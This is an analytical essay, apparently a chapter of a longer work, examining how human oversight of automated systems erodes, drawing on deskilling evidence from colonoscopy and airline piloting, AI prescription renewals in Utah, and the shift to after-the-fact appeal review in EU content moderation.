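In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot runs under an agreement with a state office that can temporarily waive rules for AI companies. Patients answer questions about their health, and the software can renew about 190 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. It cannot renew controlled drugs such as opioids, and it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the software's decisions.

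Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software can act without prior approval. Supporters argue that patients waiting for a renewal may run out of medicine, so the comparison should include the harm of delay. As with eye tests, the case for the pilot is strongest for patients who would otherwise see nobody.

At the launch, the main evidence of accuracy was Doctronic's report that its software had agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A patient who asks for a renewal may feel well while failing kidneys make the usual dose unsafe, and the software can miss this if it relies on the patient's answers. Unless a doctor happens to order blood tests, there is no later check that could catch the problem, as the next mammogram or yearly eye test could in screening.

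The 250 checked renewals are too few to rule out such errors. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes among them, the highest plausible error rate would be 3 divided by 250, or 1.2%, by the rule used earlier for Level 3 crashes. At that rate, 10,000 people renewing a medicine would mean 120 serious mistakes. Utah could narrow the range by having doctors keep checking a random sample after the first 250.

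## Losing the skill to step in

A residual duty is useful only if the person can still do the job when the machine can't. According to premise 4 of the erosion argument, people lose this ability once a machine does the work from day to day. (The premise also covers cuts in reviewing staff, which matter most in content moderation.)

*Deskilling* is the loss of a human ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. It is easy to confuse with two other problems. People who trained with the machine from the start may never have acquired the ability, so they need full training rather than a refresher course. Others still have the ability but try less hard because the machine usually catches what they miss. A doctor who is only trying less hard could be back to normal the same afternoon, while one who has lost the skill will do badly even when trying and needs practice to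 recover.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the classic case for worrying about deskilling. Her main examples were industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over if it goes wrong. The argument runs:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator the rest.
2. The operator rarely controls the process by hand, so manual skill fades, especially the timing and size of adjustments.
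3. When the operator does have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the task demands more skill than usual.
4. The better the automation, the rarer these occasions are and the less practice they give.

A practiced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The out-of-practice operator then cannot easily tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

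Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace experience, and reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, which later operators would never have had. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

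She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Employers are hard to persuade of this, because they see staff training for something that almost never happens.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Medicine had almost no direct evidence of deskilling until *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

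In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a randomized trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the software arrived because doctors were still getting used to it.

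The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and it fell at all four clinics. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The days with and without AI were randomized, but the periods before and after it arrived were not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, patient mix and season as possible explanations for the difference between those periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but acknowledged that Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022 was another serious problem. The suspension freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including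 those with AI, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

The results from days *with* AI add to this suspicion. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their rate before they had it. If AI helps, as most trials suggest, the rate should have risen. One explanation is that the doctors' skills had declined so much that the software could not make up the difference. Another is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The study's data can't show which explanation is right.

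Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points, and a clinic tends to do worse after an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

Even if the fall was real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had 27.6 years' experience on average and still did almost half their examinations without AI, so it would be surprising if they lost a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That describes reduced effort, which more practice would not necessarily fix.

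### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the same idea by taking the software away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so the Norwegian percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

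| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on AI-free days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.70 times in Poland. The Norwegian results are therefore good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

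Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary effect might disappear once doctors stop using the software, which would again suggest reduced effort. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while they used it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

A Japanese study makes the explanation about timing less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors alternated between examinations with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But over three years, ordinary learning could have hidden a modest loss.

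None of these studies covers people who learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so these studies don't test Bainbridge's concern about later generations.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automatic systems piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience.

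The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) off, but the group mostly stayed on course. The pilots had more trouble controlling speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, and in one of the hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

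Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to follow a published route to the runway using radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and selects the next step. All but one could still tune the equipment, but three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

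The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments give false readings. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was odd, but had more trouble working out what was wrong. Only nine of the 16 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator, although a working one was available elsewhere in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

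This pattern matches a 1971 experiment recounted by Casner and colleagues. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, and found that their hand-eye skills survived while their recall of procedures and awareness of position deteriorated. The 747 study did not test the same pilots earlier, so it cannot show how much they had lost or whether automation was the cause. The other pilot in the simulator was also told not to point out mistakes, though a real colleague would do so.

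Casner and colleagues propose that pilots who mentally follow the computer's work keep their thinking skills in practice. They asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But the study had only 16 pilots, and it is equally possible that weaker pilots are more easily distracted.

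The difference between manual and cognitive skills matters because most of the duties left to people mainly require thinking. A driver who takes over from a Level 3 car can grip the wheel almost by reflex but needs longer to understand the traffic. A remote supervisor who approves an unusual maneuver may not touch the controls at all. People may also overestimate their readiness, because the skill they can easily feel, steering smoothly, is the one that lasts. An employer who tests only that skill will overestimate their readiness too.

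Losing the skill to step in can be fatal. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane could still fly, but one pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and the crew never recognized the stall. All 228 people on board died.

### Practice by hand

Aviation regulators have long limited how long a pilot can go without practice. In the United States, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone by looking outside, but pilots lose permission to fly by instruments, which takes more thought, after six months without practice. Airline pilots also take regular tests in simulators. Since 2019, American airlines have had to use simulators to train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to fly with unreliable airspeed readings.

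Rules for hand-flying on ordinary flights are much weaker. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety alert, encouraged airlines to promote it after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. FAA's *SAFO 17007* (2017) repeated the advice, and the agency later drew up a survey to find out what airlines had done about it. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. All three documents recommend practice but don't require it. Pilots at three large airlines flew manually for less than five minutes per flight on average, according to ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional group under the UN's aviation agency.

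More hand-flying may not help with the thinking skills that fade most. A pilot can steer by hand along a route the computer has drawn without having to work out where the aircraft is. To practice navigation, the pilot must sometimes navigate without the computer's help too. Casner and colleagues recommended practicing these thinking skills more often, possibly on ordinary computers instead of full simulators.

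Repeating the same drill is not enough either. In the 747 study, pilots who said they had practiced dealing with puzzling instruments in airline training did no better than the others. An earlier paper by Casner and two colleagues, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), may explain why. In their experiment, 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in the form they had rehearsed, but often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms.

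Varied practice seems to work better than predictable practice. In a Dutch simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practiced handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming, and the other ten faced the failures in an unpredictable order. All 20 then flew a surprise test that combined the two problems. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The test came soon after the training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

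Medicine has fewer remedies for deskilling. In 2026 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for using AI safely, but Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". Regular days without AI are an obvious remedy to try, but the Polish clinics already had them. If detection there fell because doctors were trying less hard, feedback on their unaided results might help more than extra practice.

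When the machine improves care, practicing without it on patients also means that those patients get worse care. Radiologists can avoid this by practicing on old images. The Swedish mammography trial built some practice into ordinary work by telling radiologists to read each image themselves before turning on the software's marks.

Drivers have no comparable system. Most never take another practical test after getting their license, and there is little evidence, apart from some drivers' own impressions, of how much skill they lose. The Level 3 cars sold in Germany drove themselves only in limited motorway conditions, so their owners still got plenty of practice elsewhere. Lack of practice would be a bigger problem with a car that drove itself nearly everywhere but occasionally needed help, especially for someone who had learned to drive in one.

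### Skills that nobody will need again

Some skills can be lost without much harm. Airline crews, for example, no longer navigate by the stars. ICAO's advisory calls it "undeniable" that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents, so passengers are better off overall even though pilots have lost some skills. Practicing every old skill would waste time that people could spend on the ones they still need.

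The objection holds for a particular skill if it meets these conditions:

- The machine is almost always available, and when it fails the work can wait or stop safely.
- Nobody needs the skill to judge whether the machine is right.
- The skill does not support another one that people still use.
- Enough people keep it to teach others and to test new versions of the machine.

Bainbridge accepted a version of the first condition. She wrote that where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the straightforward solution is to shut it down automatically, which leaves the operator no emergency to handle. An airliner in flight cannot stop, so its pilots have to keep skills they may never use.

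Colonoscopy meets the first condition fairly well, since a clinic whose software fails can postpone an examination or accept somewhat lower detection that day. A rough calculation suggests the loss of skill might matter little. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose using AI lowers doctors' unaided detection by the full 6 points of the Polish study, and that this effect had already lowered detection among the trials' unaided patients. The true gain over doctors who had never used AI would then be only 2.1 points. A clinic would still have higher overall detection than if it had never adopted AI, as long as AI was missing from fewer than about 26% of examinations, because 2.1 × 0.74 roughly equals 6 × 0.26.

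Evidence on a larger scale is encouraging. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for veterans, in which adenoma detection rose with AI regardless of the doctor's skill.

The third condition is more doubtful. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to steer the camera and look behind the folds of the bowel. If doctors search less thoroughly because they expect the software to find growths, they will miss those that never appear on camera.

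It is also hard to know whether people will need a skill again. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made the skill obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might be able to disable the satellites.

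## Human review only after a complaint: content moderation

Premise 4 of the erosion argument also covers staffing. Even if reviewers keep their skills, a company may stop employing enough of them once software does most of the work. Social media platforms are a good place to look for this because much of their human review now happens only after a post has been removed and its author complains.

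### How a platform removes a post

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. On a large platform it usually has four stages:

1. Detection: software compares uploads with known illegal files and estimates whether new material breaks a rule. Users also report posts.
2. Automated action: if the software is confident enough, it deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or suspends the account.
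3. Human queue: less certain cases go to reviewers, who see the most serious and fastest-spreading posts first.
4. Appeal: the platform tells the author what it did, and the author can ask for another look.

The company chooses how confident the software must be before it removes a post on its own. A lower threshold removes more harmful posts quickly, but also more harmless ones. Letting the software act alone also changes the reviewer's role. In Baum and Laux's terms, a reviewer who must approve each removal is a gate, while one who hears appeals is more like a switch that only the post's author can reach, because the removal stands unless the author appeals.

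Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for judging software. In May 2023 Meta's systems flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times for possible incitement to violence. Two reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Meta's experts decided that it did not, and the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta set up to rule on a few disputed cases, agreed.

According to the November 2026 paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, automated systems decide nearly every item within their scope unless the law requires a person to do so. Human work has shifted from deciding cases to sampling the software's decisions and estimating their quality.

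### Why platforms let software act first

One reason is volume. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Reading the removed comments at ten seconds each would take 3.2 million hours, or about 8,000 people reading for 400 hours each that quarter, and would not cover any of the comments that the software left up.

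Speed matters because a post can do harm while it waits for a reviewer. Of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020).

Software can also cover languages for which a company has few or no reviewers. Meta (2026) says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered around 80 languages.

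The work also harms the people who do it. A former Facebook moderator quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) said that moderators have to watch disturbing videos to the end, while ordinary users can scroll past them. At one company, doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

These are good reasons to automate the first decision, but they are stronger for some posts than for others. An exact copy of a known child abuse video hardly needs human review, and nobody should have to watch it again. A sarcastic post about a politician is less urgent, less distressing to review and easier for software to misread.

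### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, provides for human review at the appeal stage. A platform may remove a post without anyone checking it first. It must then send the author a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation. EU privacy law generally restricts fully automated decisions but allows exceptions with suitable safeguards, and the DSA's complaint procedure is such a safeguard.

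Under Article 20, the user who posted the content has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Users who lose can go to court or to an independent dispute body, although DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* notes that these bodies' decisions are not binding.

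It is unclear whether a person must look at every complaint. Griffin and Stallman argue that this is unnecessary, citing Recital 58, a passage explaining the law's purpose, which says that complaint-handling *systems* must be subject to human review. On their reading, staff could supervise the system as a whole. But the text of the article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, fits this reading less well, because the decisions that may not be solely automated are the ones that platforms must explain to individual complainants. Courts can use a recital to help interpret an article, but not to override it.

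Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is stronger. Overworked reviewers who have to glance at every complaint will tend to approve whatever the software did. A smaller, better-trained and better-paid group could instead examine representative samples and correct the system's recurring mistakes, while people who lost a whole account would still get a thorough human review. This might prevent more errors overall. But if the software wrongly removed someone's post and then rejected the complaint, that person might never reach a human.

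Other EU laws add duties for particular cases. The Copyright Directive requires human review of disputed decisions to block uploads. The European Media Freedom Act generally gives news organizations 24 hours to respond before a very large platform suspends their account or restricts their content, but it does not explicitly require a person to read the response.

### Human verification of terrorist content

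The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content requires human oversight earlier in the process. Platforms exposed to such content must take measures against it. They don't have to use automated tools, but if they do, they must provide safeguards to keep the tools accurate and avoid removing legitimate material, "in particular through human oversight and verification". News footage of an attack can resemble propaganda that celebrates it, so a mistake could suppress reporting of public importance.

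This duty applies whether or not anyone complains, but the regulation does not require a person to verify every removal, or to do so before the post disappears. A company could plausibly comply by having staff check a sample of removals.

The same regulation normally gives platforms one hour to remove content after an order from a national authority. Critics argue that this deadline encourages automation. The deadline applies only to material an official has already identified, but a platform that expects such orders has an incentive to remove anything doubtful in advance.

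### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. Normally its software flagged videos and people then decided whether the videos broke the rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove many videos unchecked rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers could handle.

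The table combines YouTube's account with counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 3.0 | 2.9 |
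| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals were twice as likely to succeed after the change, which suggests that the software was making more mistakes than the software and people had made together. Authors appealed about the same share of removals as before, so a manager who watched only the appeal rate would not have noticed a problem.

The change resembles a natural experiment, because the pandemic forced it on the company. But several other things changed at the same time:

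- YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals there more than tripled. The software's threshold therefore changed along with the human check.
- It usually withheld strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, when nobody had reviewed the removal. Authors had less reason to appeal.
- It assigned extra staff to appeals, who may have been more generous or more careful.
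- People under lockdown may have uploaded different kinds of video.
- The first quarter included the beginning of the pandemic, so it is not a clean baseline.

YouTube also stopped including complaints about measures such as age restrictions in its count of appeals that June, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The change may have made the two quarters harder to compare.

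YouTube wrote that in each quarter before the pandemic, its reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. Human review had therefore been preventing many wrong removals. Even if reviewers would have cleared only 1 million of the 11.4 million videos removed in the second quarter, the 161,000 restored on appeal would equal only about a sixth of that number.

By September YouTube was giving human reviewers a larger role again, according to a Financial Times report recounted by Taiwan FactCheck Center. The reversal shows that YouTube could still call on trained reviewers. It does not prove that the company judged automation a failure, because YouTube had treated the arrangement as a response to an emergency.

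Facebook responded differently to the same shortage. It acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-harm and could not always offer appeals, so the number of appeals fell steeply. A fall in appeals can therefore mean either that a platform is making fewer mistakes or that users have no way to report them.

### The arithmetic of appeals

Appeals can leave most wrong removals uncorrected. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes 10 million posts, and 2% of the removals, or 200,000, are wrong. If users appeal 5% of those, human reviewers see 10,000 of the errors. If the reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see, they restore 9,000 posts, and 191,000 wrong removals stand.

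Some people whose posts did break the rules will also appeal. If 1% of them do, the reviewers receive another 98,000 complaints. They should then reverse about 8% of all appeals, although the true error rate is 2%. If more rule-breakers appealed, the reversal rate would fall without any change in the software's accuracy.

The break-even formula gives the drop in the software's error rate needed to offset moving human review to the appeal stage. Suppose reviewers had previously checked all 10 million removals in advance and missed 20% of the software's mistakes, letting 40,000 wrong removals through. With appeals alone, the chance that a mistake goes uncorrected, *m*, rises from 0.2 to 0.955. To keep the harm at its old level, the software's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.4%.

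In return, people have to review only 108,000 posts instead of 10 million, and harmful posts are removed sooner. This may be worthwhile for spam, where a wrong removal does the author little harm. It is worse for news, because people may no longer want to read an article that is restored a week later.

### What European records show

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight large platforms' summary reports on their EU moderation in the second half of 2025 with 630 million records of individual decisions in a public database.

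TikTok labeled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labeled none of theirs that way, although their summary reports described extensive automation. X labeled nearly all of its decisions as manual and said it had made them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Nobody can therefore calculate a reliable share of automated decisions across the platforms, even though the DSA requires companies to disclose their use of automation.

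The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that, in the second half of 2025, platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45 million complaints with known outcomes. The rate was 46% at TikTok, 12% at Snapchat and 10% at YouTube.

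These rates show that appeals are more than a formality on most platforms, but they can't be used to rank the platforms by accuracy. YouTube's low rate could mean that it removes few videos wrongly, that its appeal reviewers are strict, or that it receives many hopeless complaints. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* suggests using appeals to set a minimum for the number of errors rather than to estimate the total. Appeals are a poor basis for an estimate because the people who appeal are not typical of everyone affected. But each reversal is an error that the platform has conceded, so the total should be at least as high as the number of reversals. This minimum holds even if few people appeal, though it will then be far below the true figure.

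TikTok reported that it took 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and that 97.6% of the content its automated systems flagged as violations were violations. If that precision applied to all those actions, about 6.2 million would have been wrong. But TikTok received 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46% of those cases, or about 7.1 million. Users who complained apparently found more errors than the accuracy figure implied in total.

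The numbers could have an innocent explanation. Some complaints may have concerned human decisions, earlier removals, or refusals to act on a report, and the total includes partial reversals. An auditor who had not seen any posts could still reasonably ask TikTok to reconcile the numbers.

Very few users take a dispute beyond the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to independent bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 decided complaints. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 they decided. The Commission reported a lower figure, 52% of closed cases, for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of the year. Neither figure is an error rate, because only unusually determined users get this far, and some bodies rule for the user by default if the platform does not supply the disputed post.

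On Reddit, volunteers moderate their own communities with the help of bots, and they can correct a bot without waiting for an appeal. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined cases in which moderators' actions conflicted. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision. The bots' first action was a removal 95% of the time, while the humans approved posts about twice as often as they removed them. These figures suggest that bots err mainly by removing too much, but they don't measure how often bots are wrong, because the study covered only cases with conflicting actions.

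### Harmful posts that nobody appeals

Appeals reveal almost nothing about harmful posts that the software missed. A scammer whose post stays online has no reason to complain, and the platform sends no statement of reasons because it took no action. A person who sees the scam can report it and, under the DSA, can challenge a refusal to remove it. But victims may not recognize a scam until they have lost money, and members of a group that shares violent propaganda are unlikely to report it.

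Independent dispute bodies hear some of these cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. It reported that platforms had repeatedly left up hateful posts and deleted legitimate ones, according to Courthouse News. Each case still depended on someone noticing the post and caring enough to pursue it.

The relevant measure is recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Facebook reported a recall of 0.52 for the EU, so its systems missed 48 rule-breaking posts for every 52 they caught. It also reported precision of 0.96 and accuracy of 1.00. Accuracy is nearly useless here, because almost all posts are harmless. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, software that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

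YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for ordinary videos, which is so low that the company was probably measuring something different. It reported almost perfect recall for advertisements.

To estimate missed content properly, a platform needs people to review a random sample of the posts that remain online. Meta publishes such estimates, which it calls prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much these estimates depend on the reviewers. The estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and procedures.

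Meta also says it is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could allow much larger samples. But if the measuring system misclassifies the same slang or jokes as the system that removes posts, their shared mistakes will not appear in the results. The same problem arises when two human watchers miss the same things. The remedy is to have people continue to label some posts without seeing the software's answer.

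### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied Meta's reviewers. Meta said it would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals from users with disabled accounts and reports to the police.

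In Meta's early tests, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught.

In June the Financial Times reported that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. For some types of content, Meta aimed to replace more than 90% by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports the company's claim that the models make 13% fewer errors than people on average and find 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models were blocking harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

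If Meta's figures are right and hold for every kind of post, the company has improved moderation by removing people from it. But a 13% reduction in errors is modest. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong. With an average gain that small, the models could still do worse than reviewers on satire or in a particular language. The comparison also omits a third option, having a person check the model's less certain decisions, which might work better than using reviewers or models alone.

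Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a percentage of everything people posted, so it does not show how many of Meta's removals were mistakes. For example, if users posted 200 billion items and Meta removed 200 million, half of those removals could be mistakes and they would still make up only 0.05% of all posts.

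The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the plan with reservations. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that better models could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions more clearly, serve neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and that safeguards might not keep up with a sudden crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight, whether people or software make the decisions. The request is sensible because outsiders cannot check the accuracy claims from what Meta has released.

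The models also depend on the human reviewers they are replacing. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. As language changes and new code words appear, the company will need new human decisions to keep the models up to date. A much smaller staff can make these decisions, provided they see a representative range of posts and not only the ones whose authors complained.

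### Who is left to hear appeals

TikTok announced in July 2026 that it would cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department that handles moderation. RMIT reports that this followed several rounds of cuts to TikTok's moderators in Singapore. TikTok said it was adopting new technology, but it may also transfer some of the work to outside companies. A job cut at the platform therefore does not always mean that fewer people review posts.

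Regulators have limited power over such cuts. The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators, but it requires very large platforms to report on their moderation teams, including their qualifications and language skills, according to the European Commission. In Britain, after TikTok put hundreds of similar jobs in London at risk in 2025, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the company for evidence that users would remain safe.

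European enforcement has concentrated on how appeals work. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram broke the DSA because users who appealed could not explain their case or provide evidence. A reviewer who sees only the post and the rule it supposedly broke has much the same information as the software, and is more likely to repeat its mistake. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a 2026 European Parliament question to the Commission, concerns how the Commission enforces the ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means.

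The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how long they spend on each complaint. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints in six months would take about 257,000 hours to review at one minute each. If each reviewer spends 800 hours on complaints in those six months, TikTok needs about 320 reviewers. At five minutes per complaint, it needs about 1,600. A company that has cut its staff too far can still meet its deadlines by spending less time on each complaint, and its published totals would look the same.

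So far the evidence supports only part of premise 4. Platforms are reducing the staff who review posts, but the high reversal rates in late 2025 show that appeals were still correcting millions of mistakes. Those figures predate the 2026 cuts and do not show how many reversals were made by people.

A small staff is most likely to fail when the software makes many mistakes at once. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed. Appeals can surge after such a fault, as requests for help from Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. In 2020 YouTube could move extra people to appeals because it knew in advance that its software would make more mistakes. Companies don't get such warning of a bug, and one that has ended its contracts with outside reviewers cannot quickly replace them with people who know its rules.

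## Oversight that exists only on paper

A platform that cuts too many reviewers can still answer every complaint on time. More generally, according to premise 5 of the erosion argument, an organization can keep meeting a formal requirement after the oversight has stopped working, so nobody notices the loss.

In an invented example, a bank's software recommends approving or refusing each loan application. A loan officer must confirm every recommendation before it takes effect, so on paper a human makes every decision. But the officer handles 1,000 applications a day, which allows about 25 seconds for each, and has not overridden the software in a year.

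### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only with all of the following:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does an objection that colleagues always ignore.
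- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognize a risk and to see which action would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is short of sleep may lack this, as may someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might have the other three and use them to do harm.

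Philosophers usually also require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who intends to do the job properly. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on what could go wrong.

The bank could remove any of them without breaking a rule that a human must review each decision:

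| Condition | A change that removes it | What an inspector still finds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The officer has two seconds to veto each decision before it takes effect | A working veto button |
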